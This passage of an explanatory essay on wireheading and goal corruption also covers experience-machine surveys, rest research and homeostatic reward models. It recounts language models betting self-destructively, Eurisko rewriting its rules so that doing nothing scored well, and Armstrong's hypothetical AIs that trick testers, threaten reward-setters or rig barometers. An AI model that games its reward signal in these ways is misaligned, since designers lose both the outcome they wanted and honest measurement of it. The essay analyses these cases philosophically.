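The researchers found real but weak links between the models' internal activity and risky betting. On the slot machine, activity just before a bet explained about 17% of the variation in how aggressively Gemma bet, and about 11% for LLaMA. Pushing the activity along the direction that best predicted risky betting did not change the bets, but adding a direction built from the difference between each model's bold and cautious rounds raised them in both models. In Gemma, directions built from one game also affected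 bets in other games in seven of ten planned comparisons, one fewer than the researchers had set in advance as a pass. The risky bets may reflect a partly shared tendency, but the evidence for a general "gambling state" is thin.

Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only to describe behaviour, based on clinical signs of problem gambling. This narrow use is sensible because a clinician would also want to know whether a gambler gets restless when trying to stop, or has lost a job or a marriage over gambling. These models had only a bankroll to lose, and a model with no memory between conversations doesn't carry an urge to gamble from one to the next.

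The models did damage their only goal, since a bankrupt player makes no profit, but that looks more like a sub-goal going wrong than a craving. A profit target is supposed to mark the point where a player stops, which it can't do if it rises whenever the player gets close. A company that lets an AI agent manage money would have reason to worry about this behavior whatever it is called, and could start by setting a fixed bet size and a fixed stopping point.

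## Is wireheading a corruption of goals or the success of a bad one?

The language models that gambled sometimes changed their goals in the middle of a game. People change their goals too, and nobody faults a teenager for giving up football to play the piano. But suppose the builder gets an electrode that makes her so content that within a month she no longer wants to build bridges or see her friends, and wants only to keep the current on. Most people would say something has gone wrong with her goals, though explaining what takes some work.

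### Why it looks like corruption

The simplest reason is that she would have objected beforehand. The day before the operation she wanted the bridge finished, and the electrode gave her no reason to stop wanting it, such as learning that the town no longer needed a bridge or that she had only ever built bridges to please her father.

Yudkowsky makes this idea more precise by looking at what caused the change. Suppose an AI sets out to type "friendly", and after "fr" a glitch adds a "q". Unless the AI has a particular reason to think "frqendly" is better, it deletes the letter and carries on. He calls the glitch an extraneous cause, along with programming errors and radiation that flips a bit in memory. An AI built on this principle could accept that its future self will have different goals, as long as they came about in a way it regards as valid, but it wouldn't accept goals that came from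 wireheading. His rule of thumb is to be suspicious when the details of how a mind's goal system is built start to affect what its goals are.

Something like this happened to Eurisko. Yampolskiy quotes Lenat's account of leaving the program running overnight and finding it "dead" the next morning. It had changed its rules of judgement so that making no errors counted for as much as making new discoveries, and it could avoid errors perfectly by doing nothing. Eurisko could edit its rules, and the edited rules were easier to satisfy, but it hadn't found any evidence that discoveries were worthless.

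Wireheading also defeats the purpose of the reward signal. The builder's satisfaction was useful because it usually followed good work, but the electrode produces it whatever she does. This argument depends on whose purpose counts. Sexual pleasure evolved because it leads to children, and Yampolskiy includes sex with contraception among his loose examples of wireheading. Couples who use contraception rarely think it has corrupted their goals, because they never wanted as many children as possible. But the builder did want her satisfaction to reflect good work, and would have been upset to learn that a colleague had faked the inspections she was pleased about.

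Finally, the electrode gives her no reason to do anything except protect the current, whereas friendship gives her reasons to do other things, such as learning to cook or helping someone move house. Leading to nothing else isn't a fault on its own, since an evening with friends doesn't have to lead to anything either. But here it makes the change hard to reverse, because nothing she now does will bring her back into contact with the things she used to care about.

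### Becoming a parent or finding religion

Many ordinary changes of goal pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose the builder has no electrode and wants above all to build the longest bridge in the country. Then she unexpectedly has a daughter, and two years later she turns down the contract because it would mean living abroad. Her earlier self might have been dismayed, but few people would call the change corruption, because her love for the child works as such feelings normally do and leads to many other things.

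*The Desire Machine*, a philosophy paper about changes like this, explains why it is hard to judge them by a person's earlier or later desires. People usually stop working for things they no longer want, so losing almost any desire looks like a mistake when judged by their earlier desires. By that standard, adults were wrong to give up their childhood plans to become astronauts.

If a person's later desires are the standard, she should acquire whichever ones are easiest to satisfy. Wanting to take up woodworking would be better than wanting to go to Mars, and a machine that altered her brain so that she wanted whatever happened would be best of all. She would never be frustrated, but she would sink into lethargy because she'd have no wish to change anything. Yampolskiy describes a similar danger with AI. A machine rewarded for making people happy might alter them to be perfectly content with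 the world as it is, which would save it a lot of difficult work.

Religious conversion shows why the cause of a change in goals matters. Two businessmen might each sell their company and enter a monastery, one after years of reading and doubt and the other after a seizure damages his brain. They would then have the same goals, which would have appalled both of their earlier selves. But the first man had already accepted reading and argument as good ways to change his mind, even if he didn't expect them to lead him to a monastery, and he had never accepted brain damage as one.

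Many conversions fall between these two, such as one that follows a bereavement or a single overwhelming experience. Yudkowsky also admits a deeper problem with judging goals by their causes. His rule is that an effect can't be more valid than its cause, but human values trace back to evolution and then chemistry, which aren't valid or invalid reasons for anything. At some point, a cause that wasn't valid must have produced a valid effect. So his rule can't sort every case, but the electrode is an easy one because it changed the builder's goals without her considering anything.

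### When the designer is at fault

This argument assumes that the agent had other goals to begin with. A reward maximiser, such as a vaccine AI whose only goal is to maximise its counter, had none. As Yampolskiy notes, such a system does exactly what its programmers built it to do. Nothing seems to have corrupted this agent's goals, since its designers wanted vaccines but gave it a different goal by mistake.

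Armstrong (2019) goes further in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, arguing that the word "wireheading" makes sense only relative to what somebody wanted. He imagines an AI that gets its reward when a human tester presses a button to show that it is behaving well. The AI tricks the tester into pressing the button, which looks like a clear case of wireheading. But suppose the tester is really a meddlesome government inspector, and the researchers just want him to press the button and go away. Then the same software, behaving in the same way, has done what the researchers wanted.

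His follow-up, *Defining AI wireheading*, tries to identify what the clear cases have in common. In his example, an AI has the task of raising the air pressure, and barometers measure how well it is doing. Armstrong counts it as wireheading if the AI rewrites its internal reward counter, threatens the people who set its reward, takes control of the world's barometers and makes them read high, or builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. He hesitates if it fills the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide, because the pressure really would have risen, even though the result would be a catastrophe.

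Armstrong thinks the difference is one of scale. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards the intended goal, it manipulates a narrow channel that was supposed to measure the goal, such as a barometer, which is tiny compared with the atmosphere, and the channel then stops measuring it. The boundary is not sharp. If the domes grew and merged until a single dome covered the planet, Armstrong says, this would no longer be wireheading. He also doubts that the boat going in circles in CoastRunners was wireheading, because hitting targets is a large part of that simple game. He thinks the same trick would look more like wireheading in a much richer game, such as one about running a whole city.

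Armstrong is right that we can't identify wireheading without knowing what the measurement was for. But the label isn't arbitrary, because once we know that the designers wanted higher air pressure, it is a fact that an AI with domes around its barometers hasn't produced it.

The agent can also be the person whose intentions matter. Gordon Seidoh Worley, commenting on the post, argued that a heroin user feels he is getting what he wants, and that his choice looks like wireheading only to someone who disapproves of his values. Armstrong replied that addicts can prefer at other moments not to have the heroin. He described himself as addicted to much smaller things, such as the news, and said he had done things that he knew before, during and after he didn't want to do. He disapproved of his own behavior, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict does.

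So the objection succeeds for a pure reward maximiser but fails for the builder. The electrode removed her own wishes about bridges, which were never a designer's wishes, even if evolution counts as a designer.

### If pleasure is the only good

Philosophical hedonists believe that only pleasure is good for a person in itself. If they are right, the builder has lost nothing of value by giving up the bridge and her friends for the electrode. *Wireheading Done Right*, an essay that tries to make the best case for wireheading, argues that people use the idea to end arguments about hedonism instead of thinking it through, partly because rejecting hedonism seems sophisticated.

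Most philosophers have thought that a single example defeats this view. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. They would think and feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend, while floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. He expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

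*Lecture Supplement on Robert Nozick's "The Experience Machine"* describes two more machines that Nozick proposed. One would turn its users into whatever kind of person they wanted to be, and the other would also produce real results in the world. A builder could come out of the second machine to find a real bridge across a river. Nozick thought people would still refuse, because they want to live their lives themselves.

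Later researchers asked people what they would choose. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave students Nozick's original question, and 66 of 79 preferred reality. Earlier, Felipe De Brigard had asked students to imagine learning that they were already in a machine and could leave it. If people refuse the machine because they value reality, they should want to leave. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reviews these studies and adds another.

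| The choice | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|
| Leave ordinary life for the machine (Weijers) | 16% |
| Stay in the machine, or wake up in a maximum-security prison (De Brigard) | 87% |
| Stay in the machine, or wake up as a millionaire in Monaco (De Brigard) | 50% |
| Choose for a stranger who has spent half his life in each, and enjoyed the machine far more (Weijers) | 55% |
| Choose for the same stranger, if both lives are equally enjoyable (Rowland) | 10% |

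It isn't surprising that people would rather stay in a machine than wake up in prison, but half of the students offered a rich and pleasant real life in Monaco also chose to stay. De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are, and adds in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) that people may also be averse to risk. If so, some people who refuse Nozick's machine are attached to the life they have, whether or not it is real.

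The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. De Brigard asked only 24 students his prison question. Attachment to one's present life may also be sensible, since leaving it means losing everyone one knows. A builder who turns down the electrode because of her friends isn't being irrational. The philosopher Basil Smith made this point about attachment, and Weijers (2018) set out to test it in *Experience machine experiments* by varying which relationships people could keep.

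Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger. The stranger is used to both lives, and the person answering has nothing to lose. The answers split almost evenly, and in a group of this size 55% can't be distinguished from half. Weijers concludes that this version gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter.

Rowland objects that the machine was much more enjoyable in that version, so people might have chosen it even if they thought reality had some value of its own. When he made the two lives equally pleasant, 73 of 81 people chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls this study seriously flawed because people couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had partly dealt with that by asking people to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

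A better criticism is that the question was too easy. If two lives are equally pleasant, anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters should choose the real one. Together, the surveys suggest that most people place some value on reality, but many would give it up for enough pleasure.

Unlike these machines, an electrode gives pleasure without an imaginary world. The closest comparison is a 2018 study by Hindriks and Douven, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In that study, 29% of people chose pleasure when it came from a machine, but 53% did when it came from a pill that left their perception of the world intact. However, someone might well accept such a pill expecting to keep their job and friends, both of which the wireheaded builder gives up.

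People sometimes turn down relief in real life too. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) repeats the story that Freud refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking clearly in torment to being confused and euphoric. A hedonist can say that Freud made a mistake. A survey can't prove otherwise, because a majority may value something that has no value in itself, as many people do with money.

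Even a hedonist has reasons to hesitate about the electrode, besides the risk that it produces wanting without liking. If she cares about everyone's pleasure, not just her own, she would do more good by staying unplugged if she could persuade two other people to plug in.

But suppose hedonism is true and the electrode feels wonderful. The builder would then be better off, but a fault could still have changed her goals. A blow to the head might, by luck, make a cruel man kind, but it wouldn't have persuaded him of anything. Calling wireheading goal corruption is a claim about how an agent's goals changed, not about whether the agent's life got better or worse. The objection is decisive only for someone who was a convinced hedonist before the operation, because she would have asked for the electrode and it would have given her what she had always wanted.

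### The agent that is glad it did it

The wireheaded builder might say that she has never been happier and that her old worries about bridges seem silly. It isn't obvious why her earlier views should still count.

Parfit shows that being glad of a choice afterwards doesn't prove it was the better one. Suppose he can spend the evening at a party or at home reading *King Lear*, and whichever he chose, he would never regret it. If a lack of regret showed that a choice was the better one, each evening would be better than the other. He suggests instead comparing how strongly he would prefer each choice after making it. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have stayed at home, staying at home is better.

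That works well for evenings, but by the same standard almost anyone should choose the electrode, since the current can make the builder as glad as her brain allows.

In another of Parfit's examples, he offers to inject you with a highly addictive drug that has no pleasant or unpleasant effects. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire becomes painful only if you don't satisfy it within an hour, and he will give you all the supplies you need. Otherwise you will live exactly as you do now.

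Suppose we score a person's life by adding up satisfied desires and subtracting frustrated ones, each according to its strength. Say the morning craving has a strength of 10 and your wish not to be an addict has a strength of 5. Each day you gain 10 points by satisfying the craving and lose 5 because the wish is frustrated, so after a year the drug has improved your life by more than 1,800 points. Parfit finds this absurd, and he seems to be right. You have gained a need and the means to meet it, which leaves you about where you started, except that you now have to keep the drug and a syringe with you.

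We can't solve this problem simply by ignoring every desire that a person would rather not have. Someone in severe pain strongly wants it to stop, and would rather not have to want that. If we ignored that desire, we would have to conclude that the pain wasn't bad for them.

Parfit therefore favors counting only what he calls global preferences, which are about a whole life or a large part of one. You would prefer a life without the drug, and you would still prefer it after years of satisfied cravings. You took the cravings into account when you formed that preference, so there is no need to count them separately. This explains what is wrong with measuring a wireheaded life by its satisfied desires. The builder could press a button 5,000 times an hour, wanting each press and getting it, and still prefer a different life.

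But Parfit's addict regrets the drug, and a thoroughly wireheaded builder doesn't regret the electrode. Her global preference, the one about her life as a whole, has changed too, so it differs from the one her earlier self had. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses a similar puzzle, in which a pill would make a happy person abandon their career, their goals and the people they love, and be more satisfied as a result. The essay argues that taking the pill could be worse for them if they currently prefer to honour those attachments. That may be so, but the argument assumes that their current preferences deserve priority.

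One good reason to give the builder's earlier judgement more weight is that it depended on the facts. She would have abandoned the bridge if the rock under it had turned out to be bad, and she would have stopped calling a friend who betrayed her. Her present approval depends only on the electrical current. She would be just as pleased if the bridge had collapsed with people on it, so her approval is poor evidence that her new life is good.

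This also explains why a parent's approval counts for more. Parents' opinion of their new life depends on how that life is going. They worry when a child is ill and are relieved when she recovers, and some regret having children.

An earlier judgement doesn't always deserve priority, however. A severely depressed man may refuse treatment because he is certain that nothing will help. If his family talks him into brain stimulation and it lifts his mood, he may be glad they did, and he can now respond to good news as well as bad. The builder's earlier judgement could also be unreliable if it came mostly from the attachment to a familiar life that De Brigard describes.

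*The Desire Machine* instead argues that you benefit more from getting what you want when it is more worth wanting. A person altered to want whatever happens would want every injustice, and would gain little from having those desires satisfied. On this view, something could be wrong with the wireheaded builder's life even if she had been born that way. The drawback is that a person's own desires no longer settle what is good for her, so somebody has to say what is worth wanting, and a hedonist will say pleasure.

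A more practical test is to turn off the current, wait for any craving to fade, and ask her again. She would remember both lives and could judge them without the current influencing her answer. If she went back to the bridge, that would be strong evidence that the electrode had corrupted her goals. If she thought it over for several months and calmly asked for the electrode back, it would be much harder to say that her earlier self knew better.

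## When is pleasure harmless?

Most pleasures raise easier questions than the electrode does. The builder can play the violin for an hour after work and be back on site in the morning with the same goals. Her music might be harmless because it is a restorative pleasure, one that renews her capacity to pursue her other goals. Or it might be harmless because she values music for its own sake, as one final goal among several, and still leaves enough time for the rest.

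Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* treats amusement only as a form of rest. He thinks it would be strange to work hard and suffer all one's life just to amuse oneself. He agrees with Anacharsis that people should amuse themselves in order to exert themselves, since nobody can work continuously without relaxing.

Aristotle argues that happiness must be an activity rather than a state, since otherwise a man who slept through his whole life could be happy. The builder with the electrode would not be happy by this standard, however good she felt.

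His argument shows that amusement is a poor candidate for the whole point of life, but not that its only value is as rest. A retired builder who plays the violin all afternoon has no work to rest for, and few people would call her afternoon wasted. Still, play may have started as a means to other ends. Marklund and colleagues mention an idea from evolutionary biology that animals have a built-in desire for play because it indirectly helped their ancestors survive and reproduce.

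### How the same hour can help or hurt

Suppose the builder gets 1 unit of work done in her first hour, 0.8 in the second, then 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in the next three, and nothing after that until she rests. An hour of music leaves her fully rested. The table shows four ways to spend 12 hours.

| Schedule | Hours of music | Work done | Total value if each hour of music is also worth 0.5 in itself |
|---|---|---|---|
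| Work without a break | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| An hour of music after every three of work | 3 | 7.2 | 8.7 |
| Alternate hours of work and music | 6 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Music all day | 12 | 0 | 6.0 |

If she takes a break after every three hours, she gets 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.4 done in each of three blocks, or 7.2 in total. That is more than twice what she gets done without a break, even though she works only nine hours.

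If she places each hour of music where it helps most, only the first three increase her day's work. The first raises it from 3.0 to 6.0 units, the second adds 1.6, and the third adds 0.2. The fourth reduces it by 0.4, and each hour from the seventh onwards reduces it by a full unit. She may enjoy the seventh hour as much as the first, so she can't tell from her enjoyment alone when music has stopped helping her work and begun to displace it.

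The last column is for a builder who also values music for itself. For her, alternating hours of work and music is better than taking a break after every three hours of work, because she loses 1.2 units of work but gains three more hours of music, worth 1.5. She builds less than she could, but nothing has gone wrong, since she is trading one of her final goals against another at a rate she accepts.

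This only works while an hour of music is worth fairly little. If it were worth more than 1, music all day would be her best plan, because an hour of work never yields more than 1. Marklund and colleagues' example had the same weakness, because its agent could collect a modest reward at any time and so never went on to a large one. People are usually protected because the tenth hour of music is worth less to them than the first.

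An agent can also rest too little. If the builder looks only one hour ahead, she keeps working in her fifth hour, because she would get 0.2 units done by working and none by resting. By the sixth hour she gets nothing done either way, so she still sees no reason to stop. She ends the day with 3.0 units of the bridge built, less than if she had rested.

### What rest does for people at work

Real people don't recover completely in an hour, but psychologists describe recovery in much the same way. In Theo Meijman and Gijsbertus Mulder's effort-recovery model, work activates systems in the body and mind that return to baseline once the demands stop. According to *Benefits of Psychological Detachment From Work*, people who can't stop thinking about work are still tired the next day, have to put in more effort to do the same job, and so need more recovery than before. Over time this can lead to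 lasting fatigue and poor sleep.

According to *Unable to Switch Off*, Sabine Sonnentag and Charlotte Fritz divided recovery into four experiences: detachment (not thinking about work), relaxation, mastery (such as learning a language) and control over one's free time. *Recovery Experiences for Work and Health Outcomes* combined results from 316 samples with 99,329 people. People who relaxed more or had more mastery experiences tended to perform better and be more engaged at work. Those who detached more tended to be less exhausted, but they did not tend to perform better. So an evening that takes the builder's mind off the bridge may leave her less exhausted without improving her work on it.

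Most such studies observe people without assigning them to rest, and people whose jobs are going well may find it easier to relax. Experiments on short breaks avoid this problem. *Give me a break!* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) combined 22 samples in which some people took breaks of up to ten minutes between tasks. The breaks reduced fatigue (d = 0.35) and increased energy (d = 0.36), so the average person who took a break felt more energetic than about 64% of the comparison group.

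The overall effect of breaks on performance was only 0.16, small enough to be due to chance. Breaks clearly helped only on less demanding mental tasks, and longer breaks helped more. Albulescu and colleagues suggest that people may need more than ten minutes to recover from highly draining work.

A restful evening helps for part of the next day. Maike Arnold and Sonnentag collected diaries covering 887 days from 124 employees, according to the University of Mannheim's *Taking time to decompress in the evening can improve your mood*. After evenings when they had recovered better than usual, people started work more awake, calmer and in a better mood, though their alertness and calm then declined faster during the day. When they had rested worse than usual, they felt tired and tense in the morning and didn't improve during the day.

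Researchers disagree about how long the benefits of a holiday last. *We Continue to Recover Through Vacation!* (2023) combined 13 studies and found a modest improvement in well-being (d = 0.25) that was gone after the first week back. *I need a vacation* (2025) combined 32 studies and found a large effect that faded more slowly. *Holiday benefits last longer than we thought* (Reynolds, 2025) reports that well-being was still higher 21 days after people returned, and that the researchers think the benefit could last up to 43 days.

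Longer holidays gave a bigger boost in the 2025 analysis, but the boost faded faster. In the 2023 analysis, length made no difference. Both results support taking fairly frequent breaks rather than a rare long one. People who stopped thinking about work while on holiday gained the most. Exercise helped more than seeing people, and lying around had no significant effect.

There is good evidence that rest restores energy and mood, and weaker evidence that it restores output. This evidence concerns rest in general, so a dull walk might restore the builder as well as playing her violin does. If so, the pleasure of playing is an extra that doesn't need to be justified by its effect on her work.

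*When Job Demands Undermine Recovery Experiences* (2022) describes a "recovery paradox" in which heavy demands at work increase people's need to recover but make recovery less likely. The builder who looks only an hour ahead has a similar problem, though tired people may also know they should stop and still be unable to put work out of their minds.

### Enjoying one thing without thinking of another

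Bernecker and Becker (2021), in *Beyond Self-Control*, argue that pursuing pleasure matters as much for well-being as self-control does. They developed a questionnaire to measure how well people can enjoy themselves when they have chosen to. Radboud Recharge's *Hedonism is as important as self control for a happy life* gives the example of someone lying on the couch who spoils their rest by thinking about the exercise they aren't doing. People who could enjoy such moments generally reported higher well-being, and the link was at least as strong as the one for self-control.

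Happier people may find it easier to relax, so the link doesn't prove that enjoyment causes well-being. The University of Zurich says that planning periods of enjoyment and limiting them might keep other goals from intruding, but that this needs more research. If the builder has decided to play until nine, she doesn't have to keep deciding whether she should be checking drawings.

However, undisturbed enjoyment doesn't show that a pleasure is harmless. It matters whether the pleasure really conflicts with anything else the agent wants. The wireheaded builder has no intrusive thoughts about bridges, and someone who keeps thinking about tomorrow's exam while playing a video game may be right to worry.

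*Beyond Resistance* (Wenzel, Friese and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 32,049 reports from 559 people, who had recorded during their daily lives what they wanted, whether it conflicted with a personal goal, and whether they acted on it. When a desire conflicted with a goal, people with strong self-control acted on it about as much as anyone else. However, their conflicts were weaker to begin with, and they indulged more when a desire conflicted with nothing.

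People tended to feel better when they acted on a desire, especially one that conflicted little with their other goals. Those who saved their indulgence for such low-conflict moments had fewer bad feelings, although not more good ones. They seem to treat pleasure as one final goal among several, pursuing it when it doesn't interfere with the others.

The evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of reports. In the two data sets that Wenzel and colleagues set aside for replication, the link between self-control and selective indulgence was only about a third as strong and not statistically significant. They also warn that the pattern may not extend to addiction. Someone's strong craving for cocaine may almost always conflict with their other goals.

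### Why most pleasures run out

An agent whose appetite for something fades doesn't need to keep watch over it. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer a mathematical account of why this happens with bodily needs. The body has a target level for each of several quantities, such as water or blood sugar. Reward is the fall in drive, D, as it was for Metoyer's programs, whose best plan was to reset their needs once or twice and then get on with the task. In this model, D measures how far an animal is from all of its targets together:

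D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current level of one quantity and h₁* is its target. The numbers n and m set how sharply drive rises with distance from the target, where n > m > 1.

Suppose n = 4 and m = 2, and the builder comes home four portions of food short of her target but lacking nothing else. Her drive is the square of the shortfall, or 16. Eating one portion reduces it to 9, for a reward of 7. The next portion reduces it to 4, for a reward of 5.

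| Portion or press | Ordinary food | Very tasty food | Brain stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | −3 | −1 | 2 |

With ordinary food, she stops after four portions, because a fifth would take her past her target and feel unpleasant. To explain overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus, regardless of need, for food rich in fat, sugar or salt. With a bonus of 2, she eats five portions but still stops, because the food continues to fill her up.

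The last column extends the idea to an electrode that gives the same bonus but meets no need, so its reward never falls. A hungry builder would eat first, since food's reward of 7 is more than the electrode's 2, and turn to the button once she was nearly full. The electrode's bonus would have to be above 7 to match the behavior of the rats that skipped their only meal of the day.

In this model, neglecting one need also makes satisfying another less rewarding. If the builder is as thirsty as she is hungry, the first portion of food gives her a reward of only about 4.3 instead of 7, which pushes her to get a drink. Keramati and Gutkin remark that nobody plays chess on an empty stomach. If an electrode's bonus doesn't depend on need, this effect wouldn't reduce it either.

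"Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability" (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proves that if an animal discounts later rewards, the behaviour that earns it the most reward also keeps it closest to its physiological targets. An agent could therefore seek as much reward as possible and still live sensibly. But the proof assumes that the animal correctly judges what it is consuming, which it has to do largely by taste, long before digestion.

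One experiment separated the taste of water from its effect on the body. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth, but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach. Yet water by either route quenched their thirst, and they stopped after the same total. Water was rewarding when it reached the mouth, but the rest of the body limited how much they took. Saccharin provides sweetness without the calories that help limit intake. Pleasures become riskier when people find a way to get the reward without what normally makes them stop.

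The model covers needs like food, water and warmth, but it isn't obvious that people have a target level of music or conversation. Keramati and Gutkin also chose the fixed bonus to reproduce overeating, so the overeating in their simulations isn't independent evidence for the bonus.

### Four tests

All this suggests four questions to ask about a pleasure. Does it satiate? Does the agent return to its other goals afterwards? Does the agent cut back when the pleasure takes more money or effort to get? And would the agent endorse the pleasure, given its other goals?

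Satiation is easy to observe, but it can be too brief to help. A cigarette satisfies a smoker, but the smoker wants another an hour later. A pleasure that never fades can still be harmless if something else ends it, such as a concert hall closing for the night.

The most direct test of whether a pleasure is harmless is whether the agent returns to its other goals, because a pleasure displaces those goals when the agent doesn't return to them. The test should be applied over a reasonable period. A builder who leaves her work on a bridge for a weekend music festival and is back on Monday has not been harmed by this test. If she is late every Monday for a year, the pleasure no longer counts as harmless.

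It can be misleading to test for addiction only by whether an agent keeps seeking a pleasure as it takes more effort or money to get. Hursh and Natelson's rats gave up brain stimulation far more readily than food when both took more work, so by this test eating would look like the addiction. People will also pay almost anything for what they need. A better test is whether the agent keeps seeking the pleasure when this harms its other goals. The builder might reasonably pay double for a concert ticket, but it would be worrying if she missed her best friend's wedding to go to the concert.

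The builder can apply the endorsement test by asking whether she would schedule the pleasure a week ahead, when she isn't craving it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would not schedule his next dose. The test can be too strict, because some people feel guilty about any indulgence, even one that does no harm. It can also be too lenient, because an agent whose other goals have all been displaced by a pleasure has no reason left to object to it. The test is therefore most useful early, while the agent still cares about other things.

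Returning and endorsement deserve the most weight because both directly concern the agent's other goals. Satiation and cost are more like warning signs that can reveal a problem before it does much damage.

### Gaming, painkillers and an all-consuming passion

Suppose two people each play video games for 30 hours a week. One is a nurse who plays with old friends after her shifts and logs off when she is tired. The other is a student who means to stop at midnight, plays until four and has missed most of his lectures this term. Only the student fails to return to his other goals, and he would readily say that he doesn't endorse playing this way.

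Barthel's master's thesis, *Virtual Activities and Daily Recovery* (2026), cites several studies suggesting that games and other screen entertainment can help people relax and stop thinking about work. That supports the nurse's view of her evenings. It doesn't show that 30 hours restore her better than ten would, and judging by the arithmetic of the builder's day, they probably don't. But if she plays the other 20 because she enjoys her friends' company, those hours don't have to help her recover.

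A third player is harder to judge. He has no job, few friends and nothing he much wants to do, and he also plays for 30 hours. He neglects no current goal, so his playing looks mostly harmless by the tests. The games may be the best part of his week, or they may keep him from finding something better. Taking them away wouldn't show which is true unless he also had something else to do.

The builder who depends on a painkiller for her back passes the tests of returning and endorsement, because she takes it so that she can work on the bridge and see her friends. She would look like an addict if we considered only how much she would give up for the drug, which is almost anything. Relief also has a natural end point, because there is no more of it to seek once the pain is gone.

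Her answers could change over time, because bodies learn to counteract drugs. Keramati and Gutkin describe animals that received alcohol every day after the same signal. At first the alcohol lowered their body temperature, but this effect faded over eight days. On the ninth day the signal came without alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because their bodies had prepared for the drug. If something similar happens with the painkiller, the builder might need more of it for the same relief and feel worse without it than she did before she started. That alone would be dependence, not addiction. It would be worrying if she began taking it on days when her back doesn't hurt, or if it started keeping her from the site.

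The hardest case is a passion that crowds out everything else. A mathematician might work on one problem for 14 hours a day, forget meals and not see her sister for two years. She fails three of the tests as badly as a rat at the lever does, because her interest is never satisfied, she doesn't return to anything else, and she accepts every sacrifice. Yet she may endorse her life completely and have thought hard about what she was giving up.

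Her passion for the problem displaces other goals, but it needn't be a fault. Unlike the electrode's pleasure, it depends on the state of the world, and she would drop the problem tomorrow if somebody else solved it. If her other goals were always minor, she has made a trade like the builder's with her music, but far more lopsided. If she misses her sister and keeps meaning to call, the passion does her some of the same harm as an addiction, even if the work is superb.

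She may also be getting less mathematics done. If she tires as the builder does, her last nine hours of work each day produce nothing, and she could prove more by stopping for dinner with her sister.
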